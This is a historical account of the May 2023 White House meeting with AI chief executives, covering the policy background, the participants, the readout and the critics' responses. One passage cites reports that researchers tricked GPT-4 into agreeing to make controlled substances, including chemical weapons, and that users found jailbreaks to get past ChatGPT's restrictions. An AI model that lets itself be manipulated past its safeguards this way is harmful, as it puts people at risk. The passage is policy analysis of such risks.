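# The May 4, 2023 White House meeting with AI chief executives

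## White House work on AI before the meeting

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and other senior officials met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, and President Joe Biden briefly joined them. It was the first time the heads of the major AI companies had gathered there since the release of ChatGPT, McCabe reported in the New York Times that day in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*. The meeting is significant in the history of AI policy for that reason, and because leading AI companies made a set of safety promises to the White House that July.

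### ChatGPT and the four companies

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes replies to users' questions and instructions. It is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. Automated systems already helped American banks decide on credit, landlords screen tenants and employers sort applicants, but few of the people affected saw those systems at work, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT. MIT's *President Sally Kornbluth and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss the future* (2024) calls it the fastest-growing consumer software application in history.

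Large technology companies rushed to build chatbots into their products, and venture capitalists put billions of dollars into AI startups, McCabe wrote. Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023) that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University researcher, thought ChatGPT had spread to the general public a fear that specialists already held. Venkatasubramanian had worked on technology policy at the White House until the summer of 2022.

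OpenAI was the best known of the four companies at the May meeting. It made ChatGPT and GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023, and described itself as a "capped-profit" company controlled by a nonprofit (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft, its financial backer, had invested $1 billion in 2019 and more in 2021, and in January 2023 it announced a further "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" (O'Brien, 2023). Google, owned by Alphabet, had released its own chatbot, Bard, in response to ChatGPT. Anthropic, a startup founded in 2021, made a chatbot called Claude.

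Google also owned part of Anthropic, though the size of its investment is uncertain. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) cited a Financial Times figure of $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. Bloomberg's *Google Invests Almost $400 Million in ChatGPT Rival Anthropic* (2023) attributed its figure of almost $400 million to an unnamed person familiar with the deal. The four guests' companies formed two pairs, each made up of a very large company and a young one it had invested in.

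### The alarm of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly.

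The letter's signatories said they did not want a halt to AI development in general, and existing products could stay on the market. During the six months, the laboratories were to write shared safety rules with independent experts, who would then audit compliance. The signatories also asked policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and legal liability for harm, among other measures. They quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might at some point be important before companies started training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

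Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on March 29 in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and the Future of Life Institute later showed 31,810. The institute invited any reader of its website to sign, so the larger number is better evidence of public attention than of expert opinion.

On May 1, three days before the meeting, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had done some of the basic research on neural networks, the technique behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He expected convincing fakes to leave people unable to tell what was true, and he worried about job losses. He also no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

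Hinton said he had left Google so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He rejected the suggestion in some coverage that he had resigned in protest against Google.

Other governments were already acting on AI. In a report that Fortune carried in April, Zeke Miller of the Associated Press wrote that Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT over data privacy and that European Union lawmakers were negotiating a broad AI law. Chinese authorities had demanded that AI systems follow strict censorship rules. The United States, by contrast, had almost no AI-specific regulation, according to Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan*.

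### The tools the administration already had

On the morning of the meeting, the White House published a fact sheet listing its earlier steps on AI. Four of the listed documents dealt with how people should build or use AI. None placed a new legal duty on AI companies, though the reasons differed.

The oldest was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page paper published in October 2022 by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Biden Administration Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) lists the paper's five principles for automated systems that affect the public: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. Under the last principle, people should be able, where appropriate, to opt out of an automated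 system and reach a person who can fix a problem.

Despite its name, the Blueprint was not binding, and neither companies nor federal agencies had to follow it. In the legal disclaimer in *About this Document*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called it a non-binding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The office added that the principles might not suit some government uses at all, and it made allowances for police work and national security. Diamond found that people who had advised the White House on AI had worried that the administration was paying too little attention to the subject, even though they thought the Blueprint was an important foundation.

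The AI Risk Management Framework followed on January 26, 2023. Its publisher, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Congress had ordered the work in a law of 2020, and NIST spent 18 months on it, taking in about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The core of the framework is a cycle of four activities for any organisation that builds or uses AI:

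- "Govern" covers the organisation's own rules and responsibilities, and applies at every stage.
- "Map" means working out where a particular system will operate and what could go wrong there.
- "Measure" means assessing those risks.
- "Manage" means deciding what to do about them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) was "intended to be voluntary", so a company could adopt all, some or none of it. The act of Congress that required NIST to write the guidance did not require anyone to use it. Guidance is also easy to revise. In July 2025 the next administration told NIST to remove the references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is working on a revised version.

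Biden signed the third document, the White House's *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (2023), on February 16, 2023. It is mostly about other subjects, such as procurement, rural development and staffing, and has only a few lines on AI. Unlike the Blueprint and the framework, it was binding, but only on the federal government. When agencies design, buy or use AI, they must do so "in a manner that advances equity", as far as the law allows. EPIC, an advocacy group, welcomed this as a bold new obligation in *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity* (2023).

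Other lines on AI in the order are weaker than the White House later made them sound. The May 4 fact sheet says the order directs agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat people worse without justification because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The order does tell agencies to use their civil rights powers against discrimination, but on algorithmic discrimination specifically it tells them only to "consider opportunities" to act. It uses the same wording about consulting their civil rights offices before they buy or build AI. Independent agencies were strongly encouraged, but not required, to comply. The order would affect companies, if at all, as suppliers to the government.

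The fourth document concerned the companies most directly. On April 25, nine days before the meeting, the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues). It argued that the laws they already enforced also applied to automated systems. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant cannot use the complexity of its software as an excuse for not explaining the decision, and the Fair Housing Act covers algorithms that screen tenants. The FTC had also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

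The FTC had warned companies that they might break the law by deploying AI before taking steps to assess and reduce its risks. This warning comes closer than anything else in the four documents to a legal duty to check a product before release. It still falls far short of pre-release review, which would require an outside body to examine a system before the public could use it. Under the FTC's warning, companies do their own checking, and the agency can act if they fail to.

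The statement changed no law, and Chopra and colleagues closed it with a note that it was unenforceable and created no new rights or obligations. Lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm that advises companies, also found no new ground in it in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023). They took it as a tacit admission that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law soon. That reading is fair, but the statutes behind the statement did bind companies, and the four agencies could take violators to court or bring their own proceedings. McCabe thought that the first concrete steps to restrain AI might well come from law enforcement agencies rather than the White House.

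Most of these measures suited an older kind of AI. The February order and the joint statement dealt mainly with discrimination, in the government's own systems and in decisions about loans, homes and jobs. OSTP had finished the Blueprint before ChatGPT was released. Millions of people then used the chatbot for purposes its maker had not foreseen, which raised further questions about issues such as disinformation and cybersecurity. The administration had little more than guidance to offer on those questions.

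### How AI reached the Oval Office

Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, just as interest in ChatGPT was soaring. He knew the technology industry well, and several people familiar with the work credited him with the faster pace that followed. One senior official called him an "accelerator", Diamond reported. From early spring, officials met about AI two or three times a week under the direction of Zients's office, and Biden's closest advisers repeatedly discussed it at their Saturday strategy sessions.

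Much of this account comes from officials describing their own diligence, most of them anonymously, but it has some outside support. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of experts from outside the government, told Diamond in June that the same conversation would have gone very differently six months earlier. Axios also reported on the day of the May meeting that Zients sped up the work when he arrived.

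Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, introduced Biden to ChatGPT. She and other aides gathered in the Oval Office with a laptop and chose a subject that would amuse him. At a recent ceremony for the singer Bruce Springsteen, who is from New Jersey, Biden had joked that an old Supreme Court case between New Jersey and his home state of Delaware gave Delaware a claim to Springsteen. The aides had ChatGPT explain the case as if to a first grader, write a legal brief about it, and then turn it into a Springsteen song. They also used AI to make a picture of Biden's dog Commander behind the presidential desk. In an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced, Prabhakar recalled the president saying he could not believe it could do that.

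Diamond dated the demonstration to early April, but Levy dated it to March. Afterward, Biden immediately asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were, Prabhakar said in TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024). The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority. Prabhakar told Levy that the main change in the president in that period was his sense of urgency.

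On April 4 Biden discussed AI with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts that Prabhakar co-chaired. Most members were academics, but the panel also included executives from Microsoft and Google, so two of the four companies had executives at this meeting a month before their chief executives came. Ambrose (2023) noted in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* that the discussion was private. The public record consists of a few minutes of opening remarks.

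In *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden (2023) said AI could help with disease and climate change but carried possible risks to society, the economy and national security. He said social media had shown the harm that powerful technology can do to young people without safeguards. He asked Congress for a privacy law that would limit the personal data companies collect, ban advertising targeted at children and require companies to put health and safety first in their products. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

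The reply made the headlines. Biden also said, more importantly for the May meeting, that technology companies had a responsibility, "in my view", to check that their products were safe before releasing them. No federal law then required AI models to pass a general safety test before release. Russell Wald, who directed policy at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, told the Associated Press that the United States had taken a more "laissez-faire" approach to commercial AI and that Biden's remarks were unlikely to change it. But he credited the president with starting a national conversation that he thought the country badly needed.

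## The meeting of May 4, 2023

### The invitation

Arati Prabhakar, the OSTP director who had introduced Biden to ChatGPT, invited the four chief executives in a letter that reporters had seen by Tuesday, May 2. She proposed a frank discussion of the risks each side saw in "current and near-term AI development" and of ways to reduce them, according to Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023). Shepardson and Bose reported in *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* that she also cited Biden's "expectation that companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before the public can use them. Biden had said much the same to his science advisers a month earlier.

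The words "current and near-term" limited the agenda. Some of that spring's alarm, including part of Hinton's, was about machines that might one day be smarter than people. Prabhakar was asking about products that were already on the market or soon would be. On a call with reporters the evening before the meeting, a senior official named the main kinds of risk she had in mind:

- safety and security, from self-driving cars to hacking
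- civil rights, such as bias in housing and hiring decisions
- privacy, such as real-time surveillance
- trust in democracy, which deepfakes could damage
- jobs, including in fields that people had thought were immune to automation

She argued that dealing with present harms would also provide the basis for responding to "much more powerful technologies" later. This argument is more convincing for some risks than for others. A company that learns to protect its models from theft will need the same skill in future, but checking hiring software for bias would not help much with a system that its makers could no longer control.

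FOX Business' *Google, Microsoft CEOs to talk AI with VP Harris* (2023) cites an unnamed source who gave a political reason for the meeting. The source said Biden, who was 80 and running for re-election, planned to make Harris more visible to offset concerns about his age, and that she would also get more "winnable" projects. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the White House could have had both motives. But the political motive would help explain why Harris led a meeting on a subject that Zients's office was directing day to day.

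### How the White House chose the companies

The White House published no criteria for the guest list. Its *Fact Sheet Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) describes the four invited companies only as American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation". It also lists seven leading developers that had agreed to a public test of their models that August. Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI were on that list but were not represented at the meeting.

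Meta was on neither list. An administration official told CNN that the White House had concentrated on firms "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, called the omission glaring and thought that Meta's record in AI and the prominence of its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, should have made an invitation obvious. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said "A.I." more than 20 times in his opening presentation on an earnings call the week before, and in April he had described AI as the company's largest single investment. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said Meta had been investing in AI for over a decade and had one of the world's leading research institutes.

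But some of Mollman's evidence supports the White House. Bosworth expected Meta to commercialise its generative AI by December, so in May the company had nothing on the market comparable to ChatGPT or Bard. Reuters had also obtained an internal memo from September 2022 in which Meta executives discussed how the company's late adoption of suitable hardware had slowed its AI work.

The official reason therefore holds if companies were chosen for having a popular chatbot in the spring of 2023. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic did not open its own chatbot website to the public until that July. Anthropic's invitation makes more sense if officials also considered who could build the most capable models, but by that standard leaving out Meta is harder to justify. The official's word "especially" is consistent with officials having used both criteria.

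Meta, which was excluded from the May 4 meeting, did not immediately answer Mollman's request for comment. The Japan Times (2023) reported that representatives of seven companies, including Meta, Amazon and a startup called Inflection, stood beside Biden at the White House on July 21.

### The evening before

The call with reporters began at 6:36 p.m. on May 3 and lasted 23 minutes. It was a background call, so reporters could quote the officials but not name them, and the White House removed their names from the published transcript. The main speaker said that she would attend the meeting and that Harris would lead it. A press officer added that the meeting would be closed to the press, but that the White House would release a readout, its official summary, the following afternoon.

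The official only partly answered several of the reporters' questions. Nandita Bose of Reuters pointed out that the European Union was moving much faster, and asked whether the meeting would cover ways to regulate AI. The official replied that the administration did not see this as a race and that Congress needed to act. She did not say whether regulation was on the agenda.

Cat Zakrzewski asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official did not say yes or no, but said that many of the companies had spoken about their responsibilities and that the administration wanted a conversation about how they would "fulfill those pledges".

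The reporters on the call already had the fact sheet, on condition that they published nothing from it before 5 a.m. on Thursday. It therefore became public almost seven hours before the meeting. Its three announcements (research money, the public test and forthcoming rules for federal agencies) did not depend on anything the chief executives might say, and the companies in the test had already agreed to take part. Some coverage did not separate the announcements from the meeting. VOA's *White House Mulls AI Oversight, Protections With Industry Leaders* (2023), for example, has a passage about the meeting that credits Harris with announcing the research money.

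### In the Roosevelt Room

Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke to reporters on their way in. Pichai said only that he was looking forward to a productive meeting on an important topic. Altman said that AI was "definitely going to be a challenge, but it's one I'm sure we can handle". FOX Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will be a 'challenge'* presents this as a reply to a question about AI in general. Bose and Shepardson wrote in *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers* that a reporter had asked Altman whether the White House was moving quickly enough on regulation. If that was the question, he did not really answer it.

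The meeting started at 11:45 a.m., according to Bose and Shepardson. The White House listed 14 participants in its readout, not counting Biden:

| Participant | Position at the time |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | Vice President |
| Jeff Zients | White House chief of staff |
| Bruce Reed | Deputy chief of staff |
| Mike Donilon | Senior adviser to the president |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of OSTP |
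| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser |
| Susan Rice | Domestic policy adviser |
| Lael Brainard | Director of the National Economic Council |
| Stuart Delery | White House counsel |
| Gina Raimondo | Secretary of Commerce |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Satya Nadella | Chairman and chief executive of Microsoft |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google and Alphabet |

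Nine of the ten officials had been on the list that Axios published two days earlier. The addition was Donilon.

A year earlier, the science office and NIST's standards experts had handled most AI matters. The president's chief advisers on security, the economy and domestic policy attended the May 4 meeting, as did his lawyer, Delery. Their fields covered most of the risks the official had listed on the call. Delery's presence may also point to an interest in what the president could do without Congress. By June, Diamond reported, officials were drawing up an inventory of existing regulations that could apply to AI and preparing executive orders, tasks that require lawyers.

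The officials who met the four chief executives were mostly White House advisers, who could shape policy and draft orders for the president but could not bring a case against a company. Raimondo, whose department includes NIST, was the only department head. Nobody came from the four agencies that had promised in April to enforce existing law against AI companies, perhaps partly because three of them are independent of the White House. Shalanda Young, who ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), was also absent, although OMB was to write the new rules for federal agencies. She spent part of that afternoon in the White House briefing room talking about the debt ceiling.

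Harris led the meeting. The official on the background call said that she would lead it, and the White House told the press that day that she was hosting it. The official papers list Zients only as a participant, though he may have helped with the preparations. According to the readout, Biden "dropped by". On June 20 Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, gave himself a somewhat larger role, saying that "Kamala and I convened the CEOs".

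### Biden's visit

Biden came in some time before 12:57 p.m., when that day's pool reporter, Christopher Kane of the Washington Blade, sent the rest of the press corps a White House notice about the visit (Kane, 2023, *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023*). Kane relayed the notice under the heading "From the WH", so even the pool report of the visit comes from the White House.

A video on Biden's Twitter account includes some of his remarks to the executives. Creative Collaboration's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes them most fully. "I just came by to say thanks," Biden said. "What you're doing has enormous potential—and enormous danger." He said he knew they understood this, and hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society" and to help the technology advance. He called the subject "really,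 really important".

According to the White House readout, Biden's visit had a sterner purpose, which was to stress that companies were responsible for checking that their products were safe and secure before release. In the remarks quoted from the video, he thanks his guests, warns them in one sentence and asks for their advice, but does not mention that responsibility. He could well have done so off camera, since he had made the point in public a month earlier and Prabhakar had repeated it in her letter. But the video is better evidence of his tone, which was friendly.

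### How long it lasted

McCabe wrote that Harris and the other officials talked to the executives for "more than an hour". Bose and Shepardson called it a two-hour meeting, as did *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*, an Al Jazeera report carried by The Ghana Report. The two descriptions do not strictly conflict. Bose and Shepardson wrote part of their sentence in the present tense, as if the executives were still inside, so their two hours may be the planned length.

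The meeting had ended by about 2:08 p.m., when Jean-Pierre spoke of it in the past tense at the afternoon press briefing. That time is calculated from the briefing's 1:25 p.m. start, which Kane recorded, and the minute marks in Rev's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre 5/04/23 Transcript* (2023). About five minutes later, a reporter referred to a statement that Harris had issued after the meeting. These times fit either a two-hour meeting, which would have ended at 1:45 p.m., or one that ended shortly after 1 p.m.

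### Accounts of the conversation

The White House published full transcripts of the background call and of Biden's June remarks, but not of the meeting. The public knows about the conversation mainly from the White House's own readout. The readout lists three subjects of discussion, which were openness about AI systems, ways of testing them and protection against attackers. It does not attribute any remark to a particular chief executive, so a reader cannot tell whether Nadella and Amodei took different positions or whether anyone objected to anything. The only commitment it reports from the executives is to continue engaging with the administration.

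In its readout, the White House also described the talks as "frank and constructive". Prabhakar had promised a frank discussion in her invitation, as had the official on the background call. A note to the press beforehand, which Deseret News quoted, announced "a frank conversation" in which officials would share their concerns about the risks of AI. At the briefing, Jean-Pierre called the meeting frank several times. The White House had chosen the word at least two days before the meeting, so its appearance in the readout is weak evidence that the exchange was candid.

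Jean-Pierre said she would not get ahead of the readout, then listed its three subjects in almost the same words it used. When a reporter asked what the president thought of AI and what he had asked ChatGPT, she confirmed that he had been "extensively briefed" on the chatbot and knew how it worked, but said she had not asked him for his thoughts.

Harris (2023) gave a first-hand account in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, but it covers only what she told the executives about their responsibilities. The only remark from the companies' side is from Altman, who told reporters afterward that "we're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen", according to The Ghana Report. In the words quoted, he did not specify what needed to happen, and he was speaking outside the White House minutes after being the vice president's guest. The reports by McCabe, Bose and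 Shepardson, and the AP quote neither Amodei nor Nadella.

Participants have since talked about the period but have not described what was said at the meeting. Diamond interviewed Zients and Prabhakar for CNN in June 2023, and both stressed urgency. Zients said that with AI "you've got to measure time in weeks", because technology would overtake any government that acted too slowly. Their interviews help explain why the White House arranged the meeting so soon after Biden first saw ChatGPT.

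In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman discussed his first testimony to Congress, which he gave less than two weeks after the White House meeting. "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," he said. He had expected a "basic framework" for advanced AI, but more than three years later there was none. If he already expected one on May 4, that may be part of what he meant by being on the same page, since Harris said in her statement that she and Biden would support new legislation.

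## What officials asked of the companies

The readout and the statement Harris issued after the meeting are the two official public accounts of what the chief executives heard on May 4. Neither contains a deadline, a required test or a penalty. Some coverage made the requests sound stricter than they were. For instance, Bose and Shepardson wrote that Biden made clear the companies "must ensure their products are safe" before deployment, though no federal law imposed such a general requirement.

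The White House readout and Harris's statement mostly refer to existing law, urge action, or state shared views or commitments. The exceptions are the three discussion topics, on which the White House recorded no agreement.

| Claim | Where it appears | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have a "fundamental responsibility" to make products safe and secure before release | Readout | Exhortation |
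| Chief executives should model responsible behaviour, adopt safeguards and protect people's rights | Readout | Exhortation |
| Companies should act in line with the Blueprint and the NIST framework | Readout | Exhortation |
| AI needs more openness, better evaluation and protection against attack | Readout | Discussion topics |
| Safeguards need more work | Readout | Shared view |
| Chief executives will keep engaging with the administration | Readout | Commitment by the companies |
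| Companies have an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for safety and security | Harris | Part exhortation, part existing law |
| Every company must comply with existing laws | Harris | Existing law |
| Biden and Harris will advance "potential new regulations" and support new legislation | Harris | Commitment by the administration |
| Harris looks forward to follow-through "in the weeks to come" | Harris | Exhortation |

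The executives committed only to keep engaging, which required very little of them. A company could break that commitment only by refusing to talk, and all four had good commercial reasons to keep talking. The shared view that safeguards needed more work was about as undemanding, since the White House did not record who would do the work or by when. Harris qualified the administration's own promise with the word "potential" and named no rule or bill.

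Most of the officials' other requests were appeals to follow voluntary guidance, namely the Blueprint and the NIST framework. Such requests can still have some effect. WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023) took them as signals of how to reduce regulatory risk, and advised companies to validate the safety and security of an AI system before deploying it widely.

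### "Ethical, moral, and legal"

In her statement, Harris said companies had "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for keeping their products safe and secure. Bose and Shepardson shortened this to a "legal responsibility" in their report, while Al Jazeera shortened it to a moral duty in a headline. The difference matters because the government can take a company to court only over a legal responsibility.

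Companies already had legal duties. In April, four federal agencies had explained how laws on lending, housing and employment applied to automated systems, and EPIC noted in *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023) that the agencies defined such systems broadly. When the FTC announced the agencies' statement, its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The FTC also enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. WilmerHale noted that in May the FTC warned that using generative AI to manipulate consumers could be illegal, even if it did not harm every customer and the victims did not belong to a group protected by discrimination law. Under state law, people who were harmed could sue for negligence or over a defective product, though courts had hardly begun to apply those rules to chatbots.

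Most of these laws cover particular uses of a system, and an agency or court usually acts after the harm has occurred. None of them required the maker of a general-purpose model to satisfy an outside body before releasing it, and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to release GPT-4. Some specialised products did face review before release. A reporter on the background call brought up the Food and Drug Administration, which must clear many medical devices before sale and was already dealing with some that contained AI.

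In August 2023, Laurie Harris of the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for Congress, that the United States had "yet to enact legislation to broadly regulate AI". She listed numerous federal laws on AI, but they mainly concerned research and the government's own use of the technology.

The vice president's phrase is therefore accurate if "legal" refers to duties in particular fields, but overstated if she meant that the law required companies to ensure the safety of their products in general. Two of the five paragraphs in her statement are about her own record, including a privacy enforcement unit she set up as attorney general of California. She could sue companies in that job but not as vice president, which may be one reason she emphasized ethics and morals so heavily.

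### Openness, evaluation and security

The three discussion topics are the closest the readout comes to a specific agenda. The White House described each in a single clause, so what they would have required of the companies must be inferred from the state of the industry in 2023.

Officials asked the companies to be more open with policymakers, the public and others about their systems. OpenAI had refused to release basic technical information about GPT-4, according to Today in the Markets' *Tech executives meet senior US officials for 'frank discussion' of AI risks* (2023). An open company would at least have described its model's training data, the tests it had run and the failures it had found.

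Training data was probably the hardest thing for the companies to disclose. Secrecy about it made it harder to work out why a chatbot gave biased or false answers, or whether its makers had misused copyrighted work, the AP reported. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI startup Hugging Face, told the AP that companies afraid of liability for their training data might have little incentive to track it rigorously. "From what I know of tech culture, that just isn't done," she said. Companies that had not kept records could not disclose them, and nobody could easily reconstruct the records later because developers were building new systems on top of older models.

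Mitchell thought governments would have to decide whether companies should throw away such work and start again, and she expected American decisions to favour the companies. In *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the Center for a New American Security's notes on the May 4 fact sheet, Tim Fist, a researcher at the think tank, estimated that building a new leading system would cost around $100 million. The White House did not specify what it meant by "more transparent", which could have meant anything from publishing a few more pages to retraining a model.

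According to the readout, people should be able to "evaluate, verify, and validate" the safety, security and efficacy of AI systems. In engineering, verification usually means checking a product against its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Both are difficult for a chatbot because it has no complete specification and people use it for many different jobs, such as writing screenplays, drafting legal briefs and debugging software.

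Still, developers could test models before release. Fist pointed out that OpenAI had run a series of tests on GPT-4 with an outside evaluator before releasing it. He also described an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4 access to the internet and laboratory equipment. The model synthesised chemical compounds on its own, and the researchers could trick it into agreeing to make controlled substances, including known chemical weapons. A developer that ran such tests before release would at least learn about some dangerous abilities in time to add safeguards.

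But tests could not prove that a model was safe. Developers could not look inside a system and explain why it gave a particular answer, Fist wrote, and users had repeatedly found "jailbreaks", prompts that got ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. In 2023 a developer could look for faults and fix those it found, but nobody knew how to ensure that a model was safe before release, as officials were asking companies to do.

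The remaining topic, security, covered protection from "malicious actors and attacks". For a company, this meant at least stopping thieves from copying its model and stopping users from manipulating it once it was on the market. To help, the government was enlisting its own cybersecurity experts to give leading AI companies access to best practices, including ways to protect their models and networks.

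Security and transparency can conflict. Josh Wallin, also of CNAS, noted that the industry had come to see sharing too much information as a safety risk as well as a competitive one. The safety argument is reasonable for a model's inner workings, which a thief could use, but much weaker for a summary of its training data or its test results. Unless officials said which information they wanted, a company could cite security to withhold nearly all of it.

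### The risks officials named

In the readout, the White House listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. It wrote that these risks could affect individuals, society and national security. The senior official had given reporters nearly the same list the evening before. Harris named most of the same risks in her statement but left out jobs.

Copyright is in neither text, although people were already complaining about it in connection with generative AI. When a reporter raised intellectual property on the background call, the official said the administration was "very aware of that as one of the many issues". A recent, partisan example of the risk to democracy was a video, noted by Bose and Shepardson, that the Republican National Committee released soon after Biden announced that he was running for re-election. It depicted a dystopian second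 Biden term and was made entirely of AI imagery.

Severe future risks received much less attention. The readout refers to them only in the phrase "current and potential risks". The clearest reference is the official's remark about "much more powerful technologies" on the background call. According to the White House transcript, she made it in passing while answering a question about European regulation, and she did not describe what future systems might do. The transcript, the readout and Harris's statement do not mention people losing control of AI, although Hinton's warnings had been in the news all week.

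The fact sheet lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and safety as areas where AI raises national security concerns. Fist took the separate mention of safety as a sign of a broader fear that developers would be unable to make more capable systems reliably do what people intend. He compared this to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. That is a generous interpretation of one word, and on the call the official's first example of a safety and security risk was self-driving cars. The mention of biosecurity is better evidence that officials had catastrophes in mind, since a biological attack could kill many people, but the subject does not appear in the readout.

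### Two questions from reporters

On the background call, Cat Zakrzewski asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products. The official replied that the new AI would "demand responsible behavior from all parties" and that the government would do its part. Her reference to the companies' "pledges" suggests that the administration was relying on promises they had already made. She did not mention any consequence for breaking them, and Today in the Markets noted that she did not outline any further regulation. Large technology companies had repeatedly vowed to combat election propaganda, false news about COVID-19 vaccines and child exploitation, without success, Bose and Shepardson wrote.

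The next afternoon, a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, whether the White House wanted AI products to go through "a regulatory look under the hood before they're released" or was content with the status quo, in which companies released products and might agree to checks afterward. He said that companies had agreed to let people examine their models at a hacker convention and that Harris had endorsed new laws and regulations.

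Jean-Pierre did not choose between them. According to the official White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, she responded with the three topics from the readout and said the administration had led on AI since long before the newest products. She also cited the attendance of four chief executives as proof of how seriously the administration took the matter. One of the topics she listed, evaluation, is close to what the reporter was asking about, but wanting people to be able to test AI systems doesn't settle whether a regulator should have the power to hold one back.

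She may have had no policy to announce. Pre-release review was still only a proposal in Congress that October, when Lenhart (2023) wrote in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* that recent hearings had revived interest in a new agency that could grant licences and pre-approvals, like an "FDA for AI".

### Critics who wanted more

Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step* came out before the meeting began, so it responded only to the announcements. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer advocacy group, called the plans useful but wanted Congress to make the Blueprint's principles enforceable. He also called for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until there was a "robust regulatory framework" for its risks.

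The companies knew the dangers, Weissman said, but they were in an arms race and each believed it could not slow down. If he was right, appeals to the chief executives' sense of responsibility would achieve little, because a company that held back a product would fall behind its rivals. A law that applied to every company would remove that problem.

The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause applied to training. Weissman's moratorium would have let companies keep building new models but not release them until Congress wrote the rules. That could have taken a very long time, but companies with finished products they could not sell would have had a strong reason to press Congress to act.

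Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal-leaning think tank, also wanted stronger action, because companies were building these AI systems into thousands of consumer applications. He told the AP that the next couple of months would determine whether the United States led on AI rules or ceded leadership to other parts of the world, as it had on privacy and online platforms. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly told McCabe that there was a "first mover advantage in policy" as well as in business. European negotiators were already considering a rule that would make developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, a much more specific demand than the White House's request for transparency.

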